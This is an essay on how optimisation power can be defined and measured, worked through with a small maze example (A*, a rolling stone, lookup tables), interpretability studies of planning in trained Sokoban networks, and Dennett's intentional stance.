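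The outcomes on a real hillside can't be counted, so "equally likely" could mean more than one thing. Suppose a stone stops one tenth of the way up a pit shaped like an upside-down cone. If all heights are equally likely, the stone scores log₂(10) = 3.32 bits. If all points on a map of the pit are equally likely, the region at or below the stone's height is one hundredth of the area, and the score is 6.64 bits. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* notes that measures of size in continuous spaces depend on how one describes the space.

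According to the same notes, the baseline belongs to an observer's model, because only one trajectory happens and the others are possibilities somebody is considering. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wanted something more objective. Getting a taco takes less optimisation in Berkeley than in a desert, and this seems to be a fact about the two places. But estimating how likely a taco is by default requires working out what makes the task easy or hard, which the commenter called "the entire problem, basically".

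### Easy targets and slow searches

Other critics accept the baseline but object that the score ignores how hard the search was. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a forum thread, discusses a version of this objection from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A tiny target can be very easy to find if the space around it is smooth, as with the switches in the natural selection example. With a thousand switches and a display that counts the correct ones, trying each switch once takes at most two thousand flips, including those that have to be undone. If the display shows only whether all the switches are correct, a search could take more than 10³⁰⁰ tries. The final result scores 1,000 bits in both cases.

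Removing the maze's two walls makes the landscape smooth. The stone then rolls straight to the goal and scores log₂(15) = 3.91 bits, the same as A*. David, the commenter who had compared the climber of a single hill with the climber of a mountain range, suggested comparing optimisers by their average over a class of landscapes. Averaging over starting cells has a similar effect. With the walls in place, the stone reaches the goal from only seven of the thirteen cells, so it averages 2.63 bits, while A* scores 3.70 bits from every cell. Without the walls, the stone reaches the goal from every cell, so this average doesn't distinguish it from A* either.

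Another example from the 2008 thread compares two tasks, each requiring ten million bits of output. In the first, no two consecutive bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output has to be a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores less, though a million times as many solutions would lower the score by only about 20 bits. Yet the second task seems much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

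The reply to "Toby" was that the first task looks easy because a human immediately sees what short program would solve it, and doesn't notice the work of inventing that program. A mind that found singing MP3s effortless but had to adjust each bit separately might find the first task harder. So might someone who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each was acceptable. On this view, how impressive a result seems depends partly on the person judging it, but optimisation power doesn't.

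A variant in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) is harder to answer this way. In it, 100 million bits encode a solution to a large travelling salesman problem (finding a short round trip through many cities), and only two bit strings are acceptable. The formula gives 99,999,999 bits however hard the route was to find. Similarly, a commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with finding an input that makes a logical formula true. A random guess can have the same chance of success at both, but any calculator can subtract, while nobody knows an efficient method for solving the logical problem in general.

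These examples limit what the measure's bits can mean, but they don't refute the measure. At a score of OP(x) bits, someone drawing outcomes at random from the baseline would need 2^OP(x) tries on average to do as well. For the lists of moves in the maze, this is about 1,365 tries. That number describes the difficulty for a blind guesser. A method that can use the structure of the problem may need far less work, as A* did when it expanded six cells.

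Tim Tyler, another critic, complained that the measure ignores how much computation a search uses, and so gives the top score to an exhaustive search, which tries everything and keeps the best. With its heuristic set to zero, A* expands eleven cells instead of six but still scores 3.70 bits. The reply in the 2012 thread was that the score applies to a particular system in its actual circumstances, including its hardware and the time it has. Suppose the walker must set off after the program has taken eight cells off the frontier. Ordinary A* finishes in seven, but the version without a heuristic needs twelve, so it has not found a path by then. If the walker therefore stays at the start, it scores 0.24 bits.

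Tyler conceded that this objection mostly failed, but said that limits on resources usually depend at least partly on the agent. He added that somebody still has to specify those limits, since otherwise an exhaustive search gets one score if it runs for ten minutes and another if it runs for ten years. His opponent replied that this mattered only to someone who wanted a score for the algorithm apart from any machine or deadline. Tyler's concession seems right for the walker, but a programmer choosing between two algorithms wants to compare them in general, and needs to know what resources they use as well as what results they produce.

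Yudkowsky accounted for resource use in his definition of intelligence, which he distinguished from optimisation power. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* reports that the economist Robin Hanson proposed describing a system by a production function, which relates its output on a task to its inputs. For the maze, this description would include both the number of cells each version of A* expands and the length of its path.

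### Later measures

*How to measure optimisation power* also criticised the score for reflecting how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits more improbable than the best human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this was a property of the problem. If half of all solutions achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred can't add much.

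Several later proposals nonetheless use a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number rather than just a rank. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the preferences they represent. It shouldn't change the optimisation score either, but this has been difficult to achieve.

Altair's tentative measure was based on how fast expected utility grows relative to its current size. *Optimisation Measures* adapts it to compare two distributions, dividing the gain in expected utility over the baseline by the size of the baseline's expected utility. In the maze, A* scores 1.32 against a random cell if a cell's utility is 5 minus its height, but only 0.40 if the utility is 10 minus the height, even though both express the same preferences.

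*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, with utility measured upwards from the worst outcome. Taking the logarithm as before gives A* 2.49 bits and the stone 0.56. The post rejects this measure because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability changes the scores. It says that such an outcome can make them arbitrarily low, but in the maze A*'s score instead rises towards 3.70 bits, its score under Yudkowsky's measure. The objection still stands, since an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

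The post also examines a result by John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average length of a description of the outcome in a suitable code. Bits are still not a natural unit here, because the number of extra bits one action has over another is just its extra expected utility, which depends on the scale used. Reaching the goal instead of the pocket would be worth 2 bits with height measured in whole units, and 200 bits with height measured in hundredths.

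*Optimisation Measures* then lists six formal conditions. Small changes in the inputs shouldn't make the score jump, and rescaling or shifting the utilities shouldn't change it. Unchanged expected utility should score zero, and higher expected utility should always score more. The score of an uncertain result should be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The post proves that the only measures meeting all six are expected utility measured from the baseline, in some choice of unit. For example, one could divide the gain in expected utility by the difference between the goal and the start. A* then scores 0.71 and the stone 0.21, but these numbers add no information to the heights.

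Yudkowsky's measure meets only three of the conditions. The post's counterexample has three outcomes, equally likely at baseline, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, and another produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The first has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores 0.58 bits, while the second averages 0.79. A certain result can score less than a gamble that is worse on average because the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. A preference ordering alone doesn't determine which of the two actions is better, so the example counts against the measure only if utilities are available. Altair later came to think that optimisation should be defined by orderings alone.

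The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would make the expected result at least as good as the one achieved, so wasted effort doesn't count. A reader of *Optimisation Measures* asked why a successful armed robbery should count as less optimisation than a menial job that pays more, when the robbery is surely harder to pull off. The reply was that one may want to credit only useful optimisation, and someone who wanted money would have done better to take the job.

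The post measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. In the order the post uses, the divergence is infinite if the result rules out any outcome that the baseline allowed. A* is certain to reach the goal, which rules out the other twelve cells, and any less certain result would be worse on average, so A* scores infinity. The stone scores 0.21 bits, because a modest shift of probability towards lower cells would bring the average height down to 2. In the opposite order, the stone scores 0.22 bits and A* scores 3.70 bits, as it does under Yudkowsky's formula.

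## How simple can an optimiser be, and must it search?

All of these measures score outcomes, so how a process reaches the goal doesn't affect its score. A walker that reads its six moves off a printed list gets the same 3.70 bits as one that runs A*. Most people would hesitate to call the list an optimiser, and some also hesitate over A* because it seems too simple.

### Short, cheap and obvious

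"Simple" can mean that a program is short, that it does little computing, or that people find its solution obvious. A* is a short program, but it can take a lot of computing to run. A printed list of answers takes almost no computing to use, but it may be far longer than a program that finds them. Someone looking down on the thirteen-cell maze sees the obvious way round the top at once, without noticing any searching.

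*Measuring Optimization Power* separates this last kind of simplicity from optimisation power. People judge how impressive a solution is by comparing it with what they could produce without effort, whereas optimisation power is measured against a random outcome. People therefore give no credit for a solution they find obvious, even if a snail could never find it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. Programs often did worse than the obvious solution, which made them seem stupid rather than just weak to the people judging them.

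His other example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their optimising once, when they built it, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game. If people can see an obvious program that solves a thousand problems, they give the thousand solutions together no more credit than they would give for writing the program. Similarly, someone who has read the twenty lines of A* may feel that nothing difficult is left, although the algorithm has to run again for every new maze.

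Yudkowsky concluded that a measure of impressiveness should be built on top of optimisation power. He seems right that obviousness is no reason to deny that A* optimises. But people tend to credit the programmer, and it is fair to ask whether the program or the programmer did the optimising. This is harder to answer for simpler programs.

### The checkers player

The provably correct checkers player from the 2008 thread is far from simple if we count the computing needed to produce it. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their proof supplies a strategy that never loses from the standard starting position, whichever side it plays.

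One program worked backwards from the end of the game. It found the value of every checkers position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. Each position leads to one with a known value or to a repetition, which is a draw. This gave a database of 3.9 × 10¹³ positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Another program worked forwards from the start. It kept a tree of the moves and replies that still needed proof, and sent positions to solvers that searched ahead from them. Players must capture when they can, so lines of play soon reach the database. Most positions never had to be examined, because a strategy needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

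The stored tree holds about 10⁷ positions, and each required a search of about 10⁷ more, so the forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that storing the value of every position would take perhaps 10¹⁸ bytes, even with excellent compression. Storing nothing and searching from the start would mean examining about 10²¹ positions, on assumptions they call unreasonably optimistic. Their method stores the beginning and end of the game and recomputes the middle, which takes about two minutes whenever somebody follows a line past the stored tree.

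The finished player is partly a searcher and partly a table, in proportions that depended on the price of disks and processors in 2007. It would be odd if its status as an optimiser also depended on those prices. A commenter in the thread overstated the checkers solver's ability by calling it the most powerful optimiser possible for its task. The proof guarantees only a draw, and the tree doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders.

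### Taking the search out of A*

A* can be replaced in stages by things that do less and less, while the walker still makes the same six moves.

The first replacement is a direct calculation. Imagine a walker that chooses at random among the open sides of its cell, and let each cell's height be the average number of moves this walker needs to reach the goal. The goal has height 0. Every other cell's height is one more than the average height of its neighbours, which gives twelve equations with twelve unknowns. Gauss–Jordan elimination, the standard method for such equations, combines them until each contains a single unknown. The solution is:

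| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 96 | 92 | 81 | 56 | 29 |
| Row 2 | 98 (start) | 96 | 92 | wall | 0 (goal) |
| Row 1 | 99 | 98 | 96 | wall | 1 |

This landscape has no pockets, because a cell that is one higher than its neighbours' average must have at least one lower neighbour. The stone's rule, with ties broken by moving sideways, now leads from the start to the goal by the same six moves that A* found. In other mazes the route may not be a shortest one, because dead ends along the way raise the average. The elimination has no step that corresponds to trying a cell, and it keeps no frontier. Only the walk afterwards compares options, at most four at a time.

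Calculus gives an even shorter example. Setting the slope of x² − 6x + 10, which is 2x − 6, to zero gives the exact minimum, x = 3, without any search. Gradient descent searches for the same minimum, but starting from x = 0 with a step size of 0.1, it is still 0.035 away after twenty steps.

Some critics use examples like this against definitions of optimisation as the movement of a system from many starting states into a small target set. They object that many optimisers are not iterative, and that some have no initial guess to compare with the result. One reply is that the computer running the calculation still has an initial state and follows a trajectory from it. The critics answer that this initial state may not be the same sort of thing as the answer, in which case the target set is not a smaller part of the space where the process began. In the maze, half-finished equations are not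 bad paths that later become good ones. The reply shows that elimination is a process, but it leaves open what would count as an improvement halfway through.

The next replacement is a table, made by running A* from each of the twelve cells other than the goal and recording the first move of each path. The walker looks up its cell, makes the listed move and repeats. It scores the same as A* from every starting cell and does almost no computing. But if someone removes the wall at (4,2), a new run of A* finds the four-move path straight across, while the walker using the table still goes over the top.

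A larger table could cover this case too. A five-by-three grid, with walls anywhere, has 1,720,320 combinations of maze, start and goal, including some with no path. A ten-by-ten grid has about 3 × 10³³. The twenty lines of A* cover them all. A table that matched A* in general would therefore be the simplest device when measured by computation per question, but by far the most complicated when measured by length.

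A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a human example of how a stored answer, like those in the table, can be as powerful as working the answer out. If the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he gains far more optimisation power than Einstein had, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

The last replacement is a single stored path: right, right, up, right, right, down. The walker follows it without checking its position. If a wall blocks a move, the walker stays put and goes on to the next instruction. It reaches the goal from the start and also from eight other cells, because the walls happen to stop it in the right places. That makes nine of the thirteen cells, while the stone on its original heights succeeds from only seven, so counting successful starting cells in one maze is a poor way to detect a search.

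There is also little reason to mention a goal when describing a single path. Yudkowsky granted in the thread that, for a single problem, "This is the goal" may be no shorter a message than "This is the output". The list of six moves is about as short as "take a shortest path to (5,2)", and the reader doesn't have to work out the route. For thousands of mazes, describing the goal is much shorter than listing every path.

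### Definitions that look inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, counts a system as an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar elements for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system" (quoted in *Selection vs Control*). The definition does not depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap, for example, has been optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search.

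A* passes because it searches through partial paths and ranks them by *f*, which is written into the program. The table and the stored path fail. On this view they are like the bottle cap, because the optimising happened when A* produced their contents. The elimination method also fails, except where it compares neighbours during the walk. That result is hard to accept if the question is what brings about good outcomes, because the equations adapt to a new maze just as A* does.

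The definition has a different purpose, which Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). If a model selects from a large space by some criterion, he said, that criterion has become an objective of sorts, and we then want to know what it is. Distinguishing A* from the table makes sense for this purpose, because a person can change one line of A*'s code to make it look for the longest path or avoid the top row, but nothing in the table corresponds to that line.

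Some writers define a search procedure as one that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, whether or not it enumerates options. Elimination then counts as search, but the thirteen-cell table doesn't. Others object that this makes "search" a synonym for problem solving. They would keep the word for methods that evaluate many candidates. A* does this, but human planners mostly don't, since they may consider only a few dozen. The disagreement is largely about a word, but we can't say whether an optimiser must search without first deciding whether solving equations counts as searching.

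A stone simulated by steepest descent can meet the 2019 definition while a real stone doesn't, even if both stop in the same pocket, because the definition concerns the algorithm that a system physically carries out. The program computes the heights of the neighbouring cells and picks the lowest, which is a small search with an explicit objective. Gravity and the ground push the real stone, which computes no heights and has no part that represents the height of a place it hasn't reached.

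In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski thought the internal-search definition left out too much, and he divided optimisation into two clusters. A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output matters. A *control* process acts in the world and can follow only one path, so every step counts. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers using its sensors and may calculate its course from formulas without searching. Plants have no explicit target, but they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, and Demski thought it wrong to rule them out just because they don't search.

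The A* walker belongs to both clusters, like the chess programs Demski discusses. It has to act in the maze, where it can't undo the waste of a bad move, and it chooses its moves by a search in which a wrong turn wastes only computing time. Demski adds that a good search needs some control of its own, because each evaluation uses resources and the program has to choose the next one well. In A*, the heuristic guides that choice and reduces the number of expansions from eleven to six.

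With the table, the walker becomes a controller with no selection inside. It still senses its position and responds, like a thermostat. The stored path and the stone sense nothing, so they are closer to the bottle cap, which Demski puts at the bottom of his scale. He wasn't sure that his clusters separate different kinds of object. They might be two ways of analysing the same object, from inside and from outside.

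In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth proposed a cleaner division, based on where the search takes place. A route planner searches a map, while a thermostat or water flowing downhill searches the territory. The same algorithm can be used in both kinds of search. For example, to find the rock closest in weight to a reference weight without exceeding it, one can compare the rocks on a balance and keep the best so far, or weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there.

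A* can also search either on a map or on foot. Suppose the walker has no map of the walls and must enter a cell to see which sides are open. In the maze, each cell A* expands happens to be next to the previous one, so the walker reaches the goal in six moves. If A* breaks ties in favour of the lower cell, the walker goes down into the dead end at (3,1) and back, and needs eight moves. With a map, the same tie-breaking rule adds one expansion, but the walker still makes only six moves.

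Wentworth argues that a map has the advantage that one can make it before knowing the task and reuse it for many tasks. Searching the territory needs fewer assumptions, because there is no map that might be wrong. Commenters objected that a spreadsheet is also part of the territory, and that the difference may be one of degree. Another complained that the post never defines search. The definition matters for the stone. If water flowing downhill searches the territory, the stone does too, but unlike the person with the balance, neither compares one place with another.

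The entries below show how each case is classified under the three definitions. Some are judgements, because the definitions were not written for these cases.

| Case | Internal search with an explicit objective | Selection or control | Map or territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* and its walker | Yes | Control, with selection inside | Search in a map |
| Equations, then a walk | Only between neighbouring cells | Control, with very little selection | Uses a map; search is disputable |
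| Table of stored moves | No | Control | Uses a map without searching it |
| One stored path | No | Neither, for lack of sensing | Neither |
| Real stone | No | Neither, for lack of sensing | Search in the territory |

Only A* gets a clear answer in every column. For the other systems, the answer depends on the definition, and a comment on *Selection vs Control* gives a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these definitions. A system built on one strategy can imitate a system built on another, so we can infer less about behaviour from internal structure than we might hope. We can still use the structure to predict what happens when the problem changes, as the missing wall showed for A* and the table.

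### Finding a search in a trained network

People can check whether A* searches by reading the algorithm. A neural network gets its procedure from training, which adjusts millions of numbers until the network does well, so there is no human-written procedure to read. A trained network that always takes its highest-scoring move is deterministic, but people can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it searches or uses something more like a lookup table.

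The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have concentrated on a type of network called DRC, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before each move. It is trained *model-free*, meaning it isn't given a model of what its moves will do.

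In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted such a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction, and whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate.

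They then changed the network's plans by altering its activity. In 200 levels designed with a short and a long way for the player to walk, they altered the activity to favour the long way, and the player took it in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Changing a box's route in another 200 levels worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random alterations of the same size succeeded about 30% of the time for the player and between 4% and 32% for the box. This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it rests on examples in which a planned route changed after running into an obstacle.

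An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found a plan in the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, gaining time to compute that would not help a lookup table.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then described the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Parts of the network's memory, called path channels, each hold a grid of numbers for one direction. A high number on a square means that a box or the player will move that way from there. Starting from the boxes and the targets, the network extends these paths a few squares at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can take its place. If two paths compete for the same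 box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

To test this account, they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. There are 59 path channels and 37 others, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. They also made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network, trained only on ten-by-ten boards, solved a forty-by-forty level. They found the main components in four other networks that they trained separately.

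They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, the 2019 paper's term for a learned system that is itself an optimiser. They have a strong case on the search half of the definition, because the network builds routes, drops the ones that fail and chooses between the rest. This resembles A* more closely than anyone could have inferred from the network's moves. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. Training penalised every step, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. Shorter paths usually get chosen because they connect first. A* with its heuristic set to zero could find shortest paths in the maze the same way, spreading outwards one move at a time without counting moves. If an objective that exists only in the order of events isn't explicit, that version of A* would fail the definition too, which seems too strict.

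Studies of other networks have found less. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) examined two networks that take a maze as a list of connections and output a path. The networks solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes and had internal features for individual connections. Switching such a feature on or off could make a network behave as if it were in a different maze, though switching on worked better. In Wentworth's terms, this establishes a map but doesn't show how the network gets from the map to a path. The mazes also had no loops, so each had only one path to find.

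Training also affects which procedure a network learns. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compared language models trained in different ways on spatial tasks. In one model, the researchers erased the record of past directions at different layers. On loops of four to twelve moves, performance was near zero when they erased it in the early layers and perfect when they erased it at layer 8 or later, so by then the model had computed its position and no longer depended on the record. For simple back-and-forth moves, it used a separate shortcut that was complete by layer 2. Another model still depended on the record of directions even after further training.

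Chess networks that play without a search program show that a system can compute a good result internally and still not output it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that such networks look ahead to future best moves. It also reports that, in puzzles with a single winning move, a network often computes that move in its middle layers but replaces it with a safer one in the final layer. An intervention against this bias toward safer moves restored most of the lost winning moves.

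## What does predictability have to do with optimisation?

An observer who can't read a program can still notice which facts about it are easy to predict. In 2008, Yudkowsky used this to decide when a system is worth describing as an optimiser. In his view, a predictable result doesn't count against optimisation, and may even be the best evidence for it if the steps leading to that result are harder to predict.

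### The end without the steps

*Measuring Optimization Power* sets two conditions for describing a system by its preferences. First, learning what the system prefers and how powerful it is should reduce the further information someone needs to work out what happens. Second, no description that leaves out preferences should do this equally well. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads". Yudkowsky thought that a description based on goals does better than one without them when outside disturbances make a system's steps too hard to predict in detail but leave a narrow final outcome predictable. He called this an "epistemic criterion" because it concerns what an observer can work out.

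An observer who has to guess the goal also uses some of the evidence to find out what it is. Suppose someone watches A*'s walker without knowing where it is headed. The first run shows that it stops at (5,2), and identifying that cell among thirteen uses 3.70 bits of evidence. If later runs start from other cells, the observer can predict the final cell each time, which saves 3.70 bits per run.

The idea now opens *Optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts most of these posts. The page, which Yudkowsky last edited on 28 May 2026, calls optimisation "a viewpoint we take on a process". The viewpoint fits when we can easily predict the outcome by supposing that something forced it towards a target. Someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, or the program Stockfish can predict who will win much more easily than the next move. An observer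 can better predict a ball's path down a complicated mountain by following the slope, allowing for momentum, until the ball falls into a pit. Assuming that the ball will avoid pits and take a fast route to the bottom gives bad predictions. The page concludes that Stockfish is more of an optimiser than the ball, even if Stockfish is "in principle knowable in even more detail".

Earlier versions of LessWrong's page described the process itself, as one that systematically finds better solutions by searching a large space for small, improbable targets. The 2026 text keeps part of this description, saying that an optimisation process searches for actions and plans predicted to hit such targets. The old and new parts fit together awkwardly, because the page counts natural selection as an optimiser even though natural selection makes no predictions. This makes sense only if the predictions that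 matter are the observer's.

### Predicting the walker and the stone

Suppose an observer has the map of the thirteen-cell maze and knows nothing about the A* program except that its walker follows a shortest path. The observer can predict that the walker will reach (5,2) on its sixth move, but can't be sure of its first move, because two of the three shortest paths begin by going right and the other begins by going up. If the three paths seem equally likely, the observer lacks log₂(3), or about 1.58, bits of information about which path the walker will take. This uncertainty is small only because the maze is small. An open grid of eleven by eleven cells has 184,756 shortest paths between opposite corners, all with the same length and the same end.

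Unlike with A*, the stone's first move is easier to predict than its final cell. The first move from the start must be to the right, because that is the only way down. The final cell isn't the lowest in the maze, and the surest way to find it is to follow the moves. Listing the local minima narrows the possibilities to the pocket and the goal, but finding out which one the stone ends in takes tracing, and sometimes also the tie rule, as it does for a stone released at (3,3). An observer who doesn't know A*'s tie rule is unsure only about its route.

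In a corridor with no side openings, an observer could predict every step A* takes. The program would be the same as before, so it would be odd to say that it had stopped optimising. Knowing the goal of a process is useful to an observer when the steps are hard to predict, but a process can optimise even if its steps are predictable.

### A ball in a smooth bowl

Without the maze's two walls, the stone reaches the goal from every cell, much as A* does. From (1,3), for example, it must move right four times and down once, in any of five orders, so an observer who doesn't know the tie rule can predict where the stone will end up but not its route. Similarly, if somebody flicks a ball in a smooth bowl, its path may be hard to follow, but friction eventually brings it to rest at the bottom.

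The ball therefore meets the first condition. The second is harder to judge. We can predict the same resting place without mentioning a preference, by saying that the ball rolls down and loses energy until it can go no lower, so the ball looks like the coin that always lands heads. But A* looks like the coin too if the maze never changes, because "the walker always stops at (5,2)" is as short as "the walker is trying to reach (5,2)". Knowing the goal lets us predict more than knowing a fixed result only when circumstances vary.

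A* and the stone behave differently once the walls change. If somebody puts back one wall, at (4,2), a stone released at (1,2) stops in the pocket again, although an observer relying on its supposed goal would have predicted that it would find a way round. A* finds a path through any arrangement of walls that leaves one open. An observer can still use the ball's goal to predict where it will stop after some changes, such as a slight tilt of the bowl, because the ball will find the new lowest point.

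Counting the ball in the smooth bowl as an optimiser seems right, because the prediction is true and people call a program an optimiser when it runs gradient descent on an equally smooth function. But the description holds only for terrain without pits, and anyone who applies it to a rugged mountain will make wrong predictions.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting a system from its goals the *intentional stance*. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares it with two other ways of predicting. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designer meant it to do, so almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as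 a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

The intentional stance works well on people and chess computers, and a little on much simpler things. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, and he used this idea to work out how to protect Dennett's water pump. Even where the stance works well, it leaves many details open. In a typical chess position, it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones but doesn't determine which of them will be played.

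The danger is that we can attribute beliefs and desires to anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would and chose the desire to match. Robin Hanson raised the same worry in a comment on Yudkowsky's blog post *Optimization* (2008). He wrote that some set of preferences might explain any behaviour unless we limit which preferences are possible. Yudkowsky replied that preferences are worth attributing when they let us predict outcomes in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. He added that most things worth calling optimisers keep their preferences for longer than the time between observations.

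To tell someone where a walker ends up from each of the maze's thirteen starting cells, a sender could name a cell for every start, which takes 13 × 3.70, or about 48 bits. For A*, the sender can name the goal once, which takes 3.70 bits. For the stone, the sender has to name the goal and the pocket, then use one bit per start to say which applies, for a total of about 20 bits. Over many terrains, sending the stone's rule once takes fewer bits, because steepest descent with sideways ties covers every case and also gives every step. The corresponding short message for A* is "a shortest path to the goal", which describes a result.

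In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used message length to define when a pattern exists. Sending an image of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. The image contains a real pattern if there is a shorter description of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Such a description might be "five black bars, except for these dots".

His most striking example uses the Game of Life, which is fully deterministic. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly, one tick at a time. In principle, one can also build a general-purpose computer out of patterns that move across the grid, so a big enough arrangement could play chess against itself. To predict its next move, an observer could update a few trillion cells through a few hundred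 thousand ticks, or could work out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage it, but it takes a tiny fraction of the effort. So assuming that a deterministic system has a goal can be useful for predicting it, even when its rules would give a perfect answer.

### A formal comparison

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice of stance into a calculation. Describing something as a *device* means saying how its outputs depend on its inputs, and describing it as an *agent* means saying what it optimises. Anything can be described either way, but one description may be much better. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple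 as "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without any search, but it is far easier to describe it as trying to win than to list its weights.

The calculation begins with even odds. It then finds the probability of the observed actions, averaged over many possible devices (M_d) and over many possible agents (M_g). Bayes' rule gives

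P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, on which a triangle could move up, down, left or right. A device picks its next move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ possible devices, or roughly 10¹⁴. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and tends to take a best move towards it. Both can make mistakes at an unknown rate. The researchers chose the triangle's path themselves and compared how well devices and agents explained it. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower score means a better explanation, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

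| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there was a wall in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
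| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, so a system can count as an agent even if it is far from optimal. The path that changes balloons counts as an agent's only if the calculation allows agents to switch goals. Otherwise the agents' score is 92.1, and devices score better. The random moves show a weakness, because the calculation has to divide all the probability between the two classes even though neither explains the moves well. The researchers designed the paths as clear examples, so the results show that the method gives sensible answers in easy cases, but not that it works on natural systems.

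To apply the same formulas to the thirteen-cell maze, we can let any cell be a possible goal, treat the edge of the maze as a wall, and suppose that the walker starts out facing right. A*'s six moves then have a probability of 1/1,600 if the walker is a device and 1/28 if it is an agent heading for (5,2). Because (5,2) is one of thirteen equally likely goals, the probability for agents as a class is at least 1/364. The odds are therefore at least 4.4 to 1 that the walker is an agent. The stone makes only two moves before it stops, both to the right, and these are about equally likely for either class. Longer paths would give stronger evidence. But no path through this maze could distinguish A* from the table of stored moves, because the calculation depends only on behaviour.

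### Does it depend on who is looking?

If goals are only an aid to prediction, a mind that could compute every step would not need them. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2008, when he wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind could treat human brains like the moving parts of a machine. It seems to follow that A* is an optimisation process relative to us but not relative to that mind.

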